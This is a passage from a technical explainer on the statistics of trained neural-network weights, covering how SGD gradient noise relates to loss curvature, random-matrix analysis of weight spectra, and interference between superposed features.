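ξ = (gradient on the batch) − (gradient on all the data)

The noise averages zero over the possible batches. Each entry of its covariance matrix C is the average product of the gradient errors for a pair of weights. Along a direction v of length 1, the noise has variance vᵀCv. When a batch of B examples is a small share of the data, C is about 1/B times the covariance of single-example gradients, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise's typical size.

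In a neural network, the errors in different weights are correlated because an unusual example shifts whole rows and columns of a matrix together. C therefore has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

### Why the noise follows the curvature

The curvature matrix, or Hessian H, describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Its connection to C is easiest to derive in linear regression, as *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) does. Suppose a model predicts φ·θ from a list of features φ, and the true label is φ·θ\* + ε, where ε is random label noise with variance σ². If e = θ − θ\* is the model's remaining error, the gradient for one example is

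(φ·e − ε)φ

At the best fit, e is zero and the gradient is −εφ. Its covariance is σ² times the average of φφᵀ. For squared-error loss that average equals H, so C = σ²H/B. A feature that varies a lot therefore makes the loss curve more sharply and the gradient noisier.

With Gaussian features, the single-example covariance away from the best fit is (σ² + eᵀHe)H + HeeᵀH. The last term adds noise along the current gradient, He, but it at most doubles the variance in any direction, so the noise still roughly follows the curvature. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) likewise reports that when label noise dominates, the typical size of the noise grows as the square root of the curvature, so a direction with 100 times the curvature has 10 times the noise.

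A similar result holds for a simple model that learns which of several answers goes with each question, studied by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*. When the correct answer is random and the model's probabilities match the true ones, C is exactly H/B. Language modelling resembles this case because the same text can continue in many ways.

The relation can fail when the labels aren't random. If a regression model fits every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so C is zero but H is not. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews theoretical work showing that even a small gap between predictions and labels can break the relation. It also cites measurements in which C and H matched closely in image networks and reasonably well in a transformer.

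Some of these measurements use the cosine similarity between C and H, which depends mostly on the few steepest directions. In a simulation by Kühn and Rosenow, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but predictions that assumed C was proportional to H failed in the flattest directions.

### How directional noise can produce equal fluctuations

Near a minimum, the loss is approximately ½θᵀHθ, if we measure the weights θ from the minimum. One step of SGD with learning rate η is then

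θ ← θ − η(Hθ + ξ)

Suppose the noise is independent from step to step and C stays constant. After many steps, the covariance Σ of the weights stops changing. Each step multiplies θ by (I − ηH) and adds −ηξ, so

Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + η²C

For a small learning rate we can drop the term η²HΣH. The rest simplifies to

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

If C = cH for some number c, then Σ = (ηc/2)I is a solution, because both sides equal ηcH. All the weights then fluctuate by the same amount, and no two of them are correlated.

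Take two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, and let η = 0.001 and c = 1. The gradient noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. In each direction the weight variance is η times the noise variance, divided by twice the curvature:

- steep: 0.001 × 100 / (2 × 100) = 0.0005
- flat: 0.001 × 1 / (2 × 1) = 0.0005

The term we dropped would raise the steep figure by about 5 percent. The steep direction gets larger pushes, but gradient descent undoes them in about 10 steps, while a push in the flat direction lasts about 1,000 steps. If the gradient noise had been equal in both directions, the weight variance would have been 100 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one. So the presumption of independence would hold for these weight fluctuations because the gradient noise was not random-like.

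### What reshuffling the data changes

The derivation assumes that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, but common practice breaks this assumption. Developers often shuffle the dataset, go through each example once (an epoch), then shuffle again. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so their noise must add up to zero.

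With M batches per epoch, the gradient noise in any two batches from the same epoch has a correlation of −1/(M − 1). For M = 1,000 this is only about −0.001, but it is enough to make the noise cancel completely over a whole epoch.

In steep directions this hardly matters, because the loss erases each push long before the epoch ends. In flat directions the pushes last long enough for later ones to cancel them. Kühn and Rosenow calculated that the change happens at a curvature of about

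λ_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM)

where β is the momentum setting (zero means no momentum). Above this value, the fluctuations are equal in all directions. Below it, their variance falls in proportion to the curvature.

They tested this on LeNet, a small image network with about 137,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, by which point it correctly classified all the training images and 63 percent of the test images. They then recorded its weights for another 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps, with η = 0.0007, β = 0.9 and M = 1,000. These settings put the crossover at about 0.43.

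The full covariance matrix would not fit in memory, so they measured the 5,000 directions with the highest curvature. Only about 35 of these were above the crossover. In the flatter directions, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1. At the lowest curvature they measured, about 0.005, the formula gives a variance about 1 percent of the equal-fluctuation prediction. Across all 5,000 directions, their theory predicts that the fluctuations add 62 percent less to the loss than equal fluctuations would.

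A control experiment supports their explanation. When each batch was drawn afresh from the whole dataset, the negative correlations disappeared, and the variance stayed roughly constant over a wider range of curvatures. It still fell in the flattest directions, which Kühn and Rosenow attribute to the limited recording time. They also had to subtract a steady drift from the recorded weights, which were still moving after the training loss levelled off.

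This effect requires repeated passes through the data, so it should matter less for language models that see most of their training text only once. Weight decay could have a similar effect in a single pass. In plain SGD, decay of strength μ pulls each weight back as if the curvature were λ + μ instead of λ, without adding noise. The variance becomes ηcλ/(2(λ + μ)), which is nearly constant when λ is well above μ and proportional to λ when λ is well below μ.

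### Feng and Tu's steeper relation

Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu had already found that weights fluctuate less in flat directions (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2021). In the earlier version, *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), they recorded 2,500 weights between two hidden layers of a network trained on MNIST. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weights varied most over ten epochs. For each direction, they defined flatness F as the width of the region where the loss is less than e (about 2.7) times its minimum.

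The variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴. Since curvature is proportional to F⁻², the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls this counter-intuitive, because physicists expect a particle to wander further where the energy landscape is flatter.

In Feng and Tu's explanation, each batch has its own loss landscape and minimum, and the gradients of these landscapes differ more in steep directions. They assume that the weights have too little time to settle, so the variance depends only on how strongly the batch gradients move the weights. Their theory predicts a variance proportional to F⁻², or equivalently to the curvature, which is a weaker dependence than they measured.

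Both theories give a power of 1 in flat directions, but for different reasons. Feng and Tu argue that the loss pulls on the weights too slowly to matter, while Kühn and Rosenow argue that negative correlations between batches stop the weights from drifting far.

Part of the disagreement over the measured power comes from the choice of directions. Kühn and Rosenow simulated 2,500 weights with the same curvature and the same noise in every direction. Principal component analysis still made the fluctuations look strongly unequal across directions, because it picks the directions that happened to vary most in a finite recording. A similar problem arises when a residual's own signs are used to find a pattern in it.

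They also analysed the 450 weights in LeNet's first layer and found that the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.54 along principal components, but to the power 1.02 along directions taken from the Hessian. This is good evidence that using principal components exaggerates the relation, but it doesn't show that the exaggeration explains all of Feng and Tu's result. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation in linear networks, so the relation may have more than one cause.

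### Adam, Muon and language models

Most language models are trained with optimizers like Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, which near a minimum is mostly noise. If that noise has variance Cᵢ, the curvature is λᵢ and the learning rate is η, dividing by √Cᵢ changes the weight variance from ηCᵢ/(2λᵢ) to η√Cᵢ/(2λᵢ). Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, likewise found that weight variance under such optimizers grows with the standard deviation of the noise, rather than with its variance as in SGD.

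If the noise follows the curvature, Adam's fluctuations differ between directions. In the two-direction example, the flat direction has ten times the variance of the steep one, the opposite of what Kühn and Rosenow found for SGD. This calculation assumes that the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, which they generally don't.

Muon, a newer optimizer, replaces each update matrix with one whose nonzero singular values all equal one. Chen and colleagues note that recent large models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, use versions of it. They prove that if the gradient noise is independent and much larger than the gradient, Muon's average update is a multiple of the gradient, so it favours no direction more than SGD does. When the noise is this large, Muon's advantage over SGD must therefore come from structure in the noise.

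Some facts are rarer than others, which is one source of such structure. A fact that appears in 1 in 10,000 examples is absent from about 90 percent of batches of 1,000. Without momentum, Muon makes no update for it at those steps. In a version with only two facts, Chen and colleagues found that the rare fact is learned as fast as the common one only if the batch size is above about 0.69 divided by the rare fact's frequency, or 6,900 in this example.

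Recent measurements on language models mostly concern the size of the noise, and they conflict with the assumption that it stays constant:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found that noise in a small language model grew in proportion to the gradient and was heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors were more common than under a bell curve.
- *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that the noise grew with distance from the starting weights in models of up to a billion weights. However, the experiment moved the weights in random directions instead of training them.
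- *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found noisier gradients when small models received their training text in random order than when the order followed linguistic measures of difficulty. The difference was smaller at a billion weights.

Measuring the direction of the noise is much harder, because C has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), researchers often replace C with a single number or keep only its diagonal. Theories of language-model training also make different assumptions. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), each direction adds the same amount to the loss however steep it is, so the weight variance is inversely proportional to the curvature. If C were proportional to H, steeper directions would add more. We therefore don't know whether weight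 fluctuations in large language models are close to equal in all directions.

### How noise creates structure

Noise can also move the weights systematically, even though it averages to zero. Networks usually have many solutions that fit the data equally well, and noise can slowly push the weights from one to another.

Consider a model with two weights, a and b, in successive layers. It has to make the product ab equal to 1, but each label it trains on is 1 + ε, where ε is fresh random noise. If r = ab − 1 − ε is the error at one step, gradient descent changes a by −ηrb and b by −ηra. The difference between their squares then becomes

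(1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

Since r² is never negative, a small enough step shrinks the difference whatever the sign of the noise. With η = 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the difference shrinks by about 0.01 percent per step. If training starts from a = 4 and b = 0.25, less than 1 percent of the difference remains after 50,000 steps, and both weights are close to 1. Without the noise, a and b would have stayed at 4 and 0.25, because their product was already correct.

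At a solution, the sum of the curvatures is a² + b², which falls from about 16 to 2. Random labels have therefore moved the model to a flatter solution and matched the sizes of weights in two different layers. (Weight decay would favour the same solution, so the result alone doesn't show which caused it.)

Guy Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with squared-error loss and label noise, SGD moves away from a solution unless the sum of the curvatures, tr(H), is lowest among nearby solutions. Damian, Ma and Lee showed in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) that SGD behaves as if the loss had an extra penalty that depends in strength on the learning rate and the noise. Li, Wen and Lyu trace this theory in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025).

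Li, Wen and Lyu proved that under Adam the noise instead reduces the sum of the square roots of the diagonal curvatures. In a regression problem whose true answer used few features, this led Adam to sparser solutions than SGD and let it recover the answer from less data. Adam had no advantage in a problem that called for a low-rank matrix. The structure that noise creates therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data.

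The drift along the set of solutions is slow. It takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, while reaching a good fit takes on the order of 1/η. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 1/η² is about 11 million steps, but large language models often train for only a few hundred thousand. The drift may not get far in such runs, although the theory leaves out constants that could make it faster.

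Noise can have a quicker effect early in training. In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images. They switched off the noise at different times by using all the images at every step from then on. Networks that lost the noise early ended in sharper valleys of the loss and did worse on test images. Once the training loss had fallen below 0.1, the network almost always stayed in the same valley. Smaller batches delayed this point and led to flatter valleys.

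### Which departures would affect the outputs

A small weight fluctuation δ changes the network's output for a given input by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The variance of this change is gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of δ. If the fluctuations in different weights are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the output varies as much as it would under independent noise of the same variance, even if the gradient noise was strongly correlated.

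Unequal fluctuations change the result because outputs depend more on the steep directions. In linear regression, the mean squared change in the output is tr(HΣ). For the two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, this equals the variance in the flat direction plus 100 times the variance in the steep direction. The table compares the cases at the same total weight variance.

| Case | Flat variance ÷ steep variance | Mean squared output change, compared with equal fluctuations |
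|---|---|---|
| SGD, equal gradient noise in both directions | 100 | 0.04 |
| Adam, noise proportional to curvature | 10 | 0.2 |
| SGD, noise proportional to curvature | 1 | 1 |
| The same with reshuffled data, both directions below the crossover | 0.01 | 2 |
| Feng and Tu's measured relation | 0.0001 | 2 |

The last column can't exceed 2 when there are only two directions, but it could reach about 50 with one steep direction and 99 flat ones. Presuming independence can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of the fluctuations, depending on the optimizer. But unequal fluctuations don't shift the average output to first order, and anyone who measured the variances could correct the estimate.

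These fluctuations occur around average weights that can contain a lot of structure, even in fairly flat directions. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the component of LeNet's weights along the 35 steepest directions, test accuracy fell only from 63 to 54 percent. It fell to chance level, 10 percent, after they removed about 7,000 directions, nearly all of them below the crossover. Along many of the last directions they removed, the trained weights had much larger components than a random vector would.

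Slow drift is a more serious problem for an estimate that treats layers as unrelated, because averaging over more weights does not reduce the error it causes. Suppose a network has many pairs like a and b, each trained to a different product, with the products normally distributed around zero. After the drift, a² = b² in every pair, so the average of a²b² is π/2, or about 1.6, times the value given by presuming independence.

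## What do the singular values of trained weight matrices show?

In many trained weight matrices, most singular values are close to those expected from a matrix of independent random numbers. This is only weak evidence that the unexplained part of the weights is random-like, because singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs but not which inputs it stretches. A matrix can therefore have the same singular values as a random one and still be aligned with the data or the next layer.

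### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M, and suppose its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Square each of its M singular values and divide by N to get M numbers λ. For a large matrix, the histogram of these numbers approaches the curve

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

where Q = N/M. The curve lies between two edges,

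λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

and is zero outside them. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published this law in 1967.

The first fully connected layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has a 9,216-by-4,096 matrix, so Q = 2.25 and 1/√Q = 2/3. With σ² = 1, the edges are (1/3)², or about 0.11, and (5/3)², or about 2.78. The singular values run from 96 − 64 = 32 to 96 + 64 = 160. At this size, the largest λ typically varies by less than 0.01 from one random draw to the next. Changing σ² scales both edges equally, so the upper one is always 25 times the lower one. For a square matrix, the edges are 0 and 4σ², which is why the singular values in the earlier examples ran from 0 to 2.

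The law requires the entries to be independent, but they can have almost any distribution. Entries of +1 and −1 chosen by coin flips give the same curve as Gaussian draws. The exceptions are distributions that occasionally produce enormous entries.

### Bulk, outliers and heavy tails

The bulk is the part of the histogram that the law fits. Outliers are values that lie clearly above its upper edge, like the spikes that a large gradient step adds. A heavy-tailed histogram has no clear edge and declines gradually over a range many times wider than the bulk. Researchers often describe such a tail by a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2.29, for example, about one-twentieth as many values lie above 10 as above 1.

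A spectrum with a bulk and a few outliers divides easily into a structured part S and a residual R, but a heavy-tailed spectrum has no natural cutoff between them. In a tail with α = 2.29 and no upper limit, the largest 5 percent of the values make up only about half of the tail's total squared size. An explanation that covered just those values would leave the other half in R.

### How much freedom the fit allows

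Training changes the size of the weights, so fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law requires estimating the variance, σ². Calculating σ² from all the entries puts the law's upper edge too high, because the outliers add to the variance. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) recommend setting the outliers aside, choosing the edge and then calculating σ² from it.

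Martin and Mahoney show how the number of values counted as outliers affects the fit for a layer of MiniAlexNet, a small image network. With 9 outliers, the fitted curve ends where the bulk ends but predicts too many values just below the edge. With 18, it fits the bulk better but leaves some values slightly above the edge. They favour the second fit if the law does describe the bulk, but they averaged the spectrum over 10 training runs and warn that the difference is hard to see in a single run.

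Other researchers fit the law differently. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, start the curve at the smallest observed singular value and fit σ² and the upper edge separately, although the two aren't independent in the strict law. The extra parameter lets the curve describe only part of the spectrum. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates σ² from the median squared singular value, and warns that the resulting threshold is only approximate because trained weights aren't random Gaussian numbers.

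The number of outliers in a matrix therefore depends partly on how the analyst counts them. This matters in practice because some methods for compressing networks treat every singular value within the range of the fitted law as noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes such methods.

### Martin and Mahoney's phases of training

Martin and Mahoney compared the law with a range of trained networks. Of these, LeNet5, a digit-recognition network designed in 1998, came closest to the pattern of a bulk with outliers. In its main fully connected layer, the law fitted the bulk very well up to an edge at about 3.5, and the outliers reached about 25.

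AlexNet fitted much less well. In its first fully connected layer, the bulk faded into a long tail without a visible edge. For the second, a square matrix with 4,096 rows, even adjusting Q as well as σ² did not produce a good fit. Power laws were then fitted to 24 layers from image networks and 82 from language-processing networks, and more than 80 percent had an α between 2 and 4. InceptionV3, an image network, was unusual, with two-peaked histograms and α values of 4.48 and 5.26.

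They sorted these patterns into five main phases of training and a sixth, degenerate one. In one layer of MiniAlexNet, they produced all five main phases by changing only the batch size.

| Phase | Appearance of the spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The law fits all the values | 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | A few values lie just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk and spikes | Outliers stand well clear of the edge | 32 |
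| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the outliers spread out | Between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | There is no clear edge | 2 |
| Rank-collapse | Many values are close to zero | Needs an extreme penalty on large weights |

The networks generally did better on test images when trained with smaller batches. Martin and Mahoney suggest that small batches let training pick up finer correlations in the data, which large batches average away. But they kept the learning rate at 0.01, and a batch size of 2 gives 250 times as many updates per pass through the data as a batch size of 500. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of noisier gradients from the effect of more updates.

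A matrix may not be random even if the fit is perfect. Martin and Mahoney point out that a network can classify images fairly well while its matrices are in the random-like phase, because what it has learned is too weak to show in the spectrum. For example, the gradient step of strength 0.9 left the largest singular value unchanged.

The heavy-tailed phase is harder to reconcile with the presumption of independence. Martin and Mahoney think heavy tails come from correlations of every size, so that no threshold separates signal from noise. If they are right, removing the components with the largest singular values would still leave correlated weights.

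### What shuffling the entries shows

A heavy tail in the singular values could come from a few very large entries or from how ordinary entries are arranged. Shuffling the matrix's entries at random can distinguish the two, because it keeps every entry but destroys the arrangement. If very large entries caused the tail, it should remain after shuffling.

Martin and Mahoney (2018) used shuffling mainly to check how well the Marchenko–Pastur law fits matrices of limited size. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) used shuffling to find out where the heavy tail comes from. When they shuffled a heavy-tailed matrix from VGG16, another image network, the tail disappeared and the matrix followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the tail must have come from the arrangement of the entries.

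For that matrix, this settles a question that earlier theory had left open. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) showed that stochastic gradient descent can in principle give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution, and suggested that real spectra might reflect both causes. Martin and Hinrichs find that the entries of trained matrices almost always follow a Laplace distribution, which has more large values than a bell curve but far too few to produce a heavy-tailed spectrum.

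However, shuffling can't remove every correlation. Suppose we add 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 random matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1/64. The shift is only about 6 percent of a standard deviation, but it adds a component with a singular value of 0.001 × 4,096, or about 4.1, while the bulk ends at 2. Shuffling doesn't remove this outlier because every entry has the same shift, although no entry is unusually large.

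Martin and Hinrichs use the term "correlation traps" for outliers that remain after shuffling, and associate them with large entries or an unusually large mean. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses these traps to look for overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs caution that they don't fully understand where the traps come from, and that not every trap is associated with worse performance.

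### Spacings and singular vectors

Thamm and colleagues tested for randomness by fitting a histogram and by other methods. They examined small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three larger ones trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19).

One of their tests uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values tend to keep apart. If s is a gap divided by the average gap, its distribution is close to

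P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, fewer than 1 percent of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average. If the singular values were unrelated to one another, as in a diagonal matrix of random numbers, nearly 10 percent would be that small. Thamm and colleagues compared the gaps in 22 trained matrices with the formula and found no significant difference in any of them. Fluctuations in the spectrum also grew slowly with the length of the stretch examined, as they do in random matrices.

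But a matrix can pass the gap test even if training has changed it a great deal, because the test ignores the overall shape of the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues removed that shape before measuring the gaps, by rescaling the singular values so that the average gap was the same everywhere. AlexNet's second fully connected layer passed, although Martin and Mahoney could not fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to it at all.

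Another test examines the entries of the singular vectors. In a random matrix with M columns, each vector's entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√M. In most of the trained networks, only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly departed from this. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the weights are predominantly random, though they don't give a percentage for each network. The test also checks only the distribution of a vector's entries, so a singular vector that exactly matched an important direction in the data would pass if that direction's entries happened to follow a bell curve.

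In their own experiment with lazy training, these tests failed to detect something useful that a layer had learned. They trained a network so that its weights hardly moved, and it reached a test accuracy of 50.4 percent, against 55.2 percent for ordinary training. Its second layer passed every test for randomness, yet accuracy fell to 42.3 percent when they put that layer's starting weights back.

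When Thamm and colleagues subtracted the starting weights and analysed only the change, they found structure in its largest singular values and their vectors. The much larger starting weights had hidden this structure. The method requires the saved starting weights, and even then it can't cover every case. They give the example of a student network that learns to copy a teacher with random weights. A perfect copy would also have random-looking weights, even though those weights contain everything the student learned.

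### What causes heavy tails?

Researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws. Thamm and colleagues rejected a plain power law in six of the eight layers they tested, including five of the six from AlexNet and VGG19. Martin and Hinrichs reply to such criticism that a power law is easy to miss unless researchers estimate α and the start of the tail together. The estimation method is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because Thamm and colleagues got the same α as Martin and Mahoney, to two decimal places, in all six AlexNet and VGG19 layers.

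Martin and Mahoney tested whether a power law, sometimes with a cutoff, fits better than alternatives such as an exponential curve. Thamm and colleagues tested whether it fits well enough that chance could explain the remaining differences from the data. A power law can be the best of several candidates and still fail this stricter test, especially with thousands of singular values. Thamm and colleagues agree that the tails are heavy, and the problem for the residual doesn't depend on the tails' exact shape.

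Researchers also disagree about where heavy tails come from. In SETOL, a theory that borrows methods from statistical physics, these tails reflect correlations that a layer has learned from its data. In this theory, an α of 2 marks ideal training, and Martin and Hinrichs interpret lower values as a sign of overfitting. The theory assumes that the part of a layer that generalizes to new data lies in the tail.

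Other work gives the optimizer and learning rate a larger role. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) found heavy tails after training with AdaGrad, an adaptive optimizer related to Adam, and after training that began with a few large Adam steps and continued with small steps of ordinary gradient descent.

Heavy tails can form without gradient noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) reviews experiments in which networks trained on all their data at every step, which removes this noise, first developed a spike and later a heavy tail. This happened only when the steps were large. The paper also points out that tails that appear at step 5 and at step 190 can end with similar exponents, so the final exponent, α, is little evidence of how a tail arose.

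These explanations can be compatible, because the data determines the direction of a gradient step while the learning rate sets its size. Lauditi and colleagues found that a large vocabulary can also reshape the spectrum in language models. In all of these accounts, the tail consists of updates that the optimizer computed from data, so we have no reason to assume it is independent of the data.

### The spectra of language models

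Spectra vary between language models. Martin and Hinrichs fitted power laws to the layer spectra of two large models. In Falcon-40B, every layer had an exponent α between 2 and 6. In Llama-65B, many layers had an α above 6, which they interpret as a sign of undertraining, and a few had an α below 2. They suggest that the low-α layers were compensating for the high-α ones, but a comparison of two models can't establish this.

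In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found large differences between matrices in the same model. They examined BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Pythia with about 410 million weights. In all three, the query matrices had large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which process the result of the attention step, stayed much closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. In Pythia, later layers tended to have more outliers than early ones.

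Some matrices also had outliers below the lower edge of the bulk, mainly the up-projection matrices, which expand a list of numbers into a longer one. BERT's up-projection matrices have 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so with Q = 4 and σ² = 1 the law puts the lower edge at λ = 0.25. A value below that means the matrix responds unusually weakly to some direction. In a square matrix the lower edge is zero, so no outlier can fall below it.

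These small outliers are a problem for any explanation that keeps only the largest singular values, including one based on SETOL's assumption about the tail. Such an explanation would leave them in the residual, although they may be as much a product of training as the large ones. Staats and colleagues also found that deleting them can damage a model.

### Rotation leaves the singular values unchanged

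In matrix notation, the singular value decomposition is W = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, and U and V contain the output and input directions. If we rotate the inputs by a matrix O₁ and the outputs by a matrix O₂, we get

O₂WO₁ = (O₂U) Σ (VᵀO₁)

The directions have changed but Σ has not, so any test that uses only singular values, including the Marchenko–Pastur fit and the gap test, must give the same result before and after the change.

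Two weight matrices with the same singular values can have very different effects on the same input. Take a square Gaussian matrix with singular values between 0 and 2, and an input x of length 1. If x is unrelated to the matrix, the output has a length of about 1. Rotating the matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, but the output's length becomes 2 if the matrix's strongest input direction now matches x, and nearly 0 if its weakest one does.

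If x points in a random direction, the rotated matrix has exactly the same distribution as a fresh Gaussian draw, so no test of the matrix can detect the alignment without using x. The same applies between layers. In the earlier example of a random matrix followed by its own transpose, no test of either matrix alone can detect the relationship between them.

Directions matter in real language models too: Altaf's weight changes with the right singular values but random directions ruined Qwen3-0.6B.

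### Comparing singular vectors with the data

To look for alignment, we need information from outside the matrix. Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and recorded the numbers arriving at each layer. They calculated the covariance matrix of these activations, whose eigenvectors are the separate directions in which the activations vary. For each input direction v of the weight matrix, they then found the largest dot product with any of the eigenvectors f₁, f₂, and so on:

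O = max (v · fⱼ)

An overlap of 1 means that v matches one of the eigenvectors exactly. Even unrelated directions have an overlap above zero, because the overlap is the best of many matches. A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions, as in BERT, and about 0.06 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

In one of BERT's up-projection matrices, the overlap rose above 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower inside the bulk. The query, key and value matrices examined in Pythia and Llama also had high overlaps for their large outliers. An attention-output matrix from a middle layer of Pythia, whose singular values all lay within the law's edges, had almost no overlap. But in a later layer, the largest singular values of the attention-output matrix did overlap with the data.

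Staats and colleagues also followed one layer of Pythia through training. After the first 1,000 updates, the directions with the largest singular values in every matrix of the layer had begun to line up with the activations. The attention-output matrix later lost most of this overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. The directions with the smallest singular values lined up only late in training.

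These results support treating the outliers as the structured part, as long as the small outliers are included. They are weaker evidence that the bulk is independent of the data. Singular values inside a bulk are so close together that a weak learned direction spreads over thousands of singular vectors and overlaps only slightly with each. The test also compares a matrix only with its inputs, so it can't detect alignment with the next layer.

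A better test for the bulk would measure its combined effect on an input. If a residual R with n columns is unrelated to an input x of length 1, the squared length of Rx should be close to the sum of R's squared entries divided by n. The earlier gradient step of strength 0.9 at a width of 4,096 adds no outlier to the spectrum. For an input along the direction that the step learned, the squared length would be about 1 if R and x were unrelated, but it is about 1 + 0.9², or 1.81.

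## Do features that share neurons interfere at random?

Features that share neurons interfere more or less at random when they are rare and unrelated to one another. Otherwise, training tends to fit the interference to the data, and can make it small or even useful among features that often occur together. But interference between features that rarely occur together does little harm during training, so it can stay in the weights and become large on an unusual input.

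### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in the list of numbers passing through a layer. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, scaled to length 1, the list is roughly

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

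vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the strength of feature j, and the sum is interference. If each entry of h is the activation of one neuron, features whose directions overlap must share neurons.

A list of d numbers has room for only d directions that don't overlap at all, and networks often need more. For example, Llama 3 8B uses lists of 4,096 numbers to choose between more than 128,000 tokens (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works if only a few features are active at a time.

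Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√d, positive or negative. If k other features are active at strength 1, their total interference is about √(k/d) when the signs of the overlaps are unrelated and k/√d when they agree. For d = 1,000 and k = 20, that is about 0.14 compared with 0.63.

The difference determines whether a network can correct the errors. Suppose 10,000 features share these 1,000 dimensions, and each is either off (0) or on (1). If the network rounds every reading at 0.5, random interference of 0.14 makes it misread only about 2 of the 10,000. Rounding removes most of the errors before they can build up over many layers. Interference of 0.63 is above the 0.5 threshold, so rounding would often turn an off feature on.

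Rounding needs neurons, though. With one neuron for each feature, the layer would need 10,000 of them, and with fewer, the features would have to share neurons and interfere again. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that this type of error correction is probably not worth its cost. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, but not in MLP neurons. (The residual stream is unrelated to the residual R.)

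### Why training can't make every overlap small

Training can't do much better than random directions on average. Put the dot products of M directions of length 1 in an M-by-M table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to M, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all the squared entries, is therefore at least M²/d. After subtracting the diagonal, the average squared overlap between different features is at least

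(M − d) / (d(M − 1))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap can't be less than 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. Unless a network drops some features or represents them more weakly, it can reduce the harm from overlap mainly by changing which features overlap and with what sign.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features x and then try to recover it:

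h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a learned offset for each feature. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the trained networks often placed them in regular geometric arrangements. For example, five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon, where each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two.

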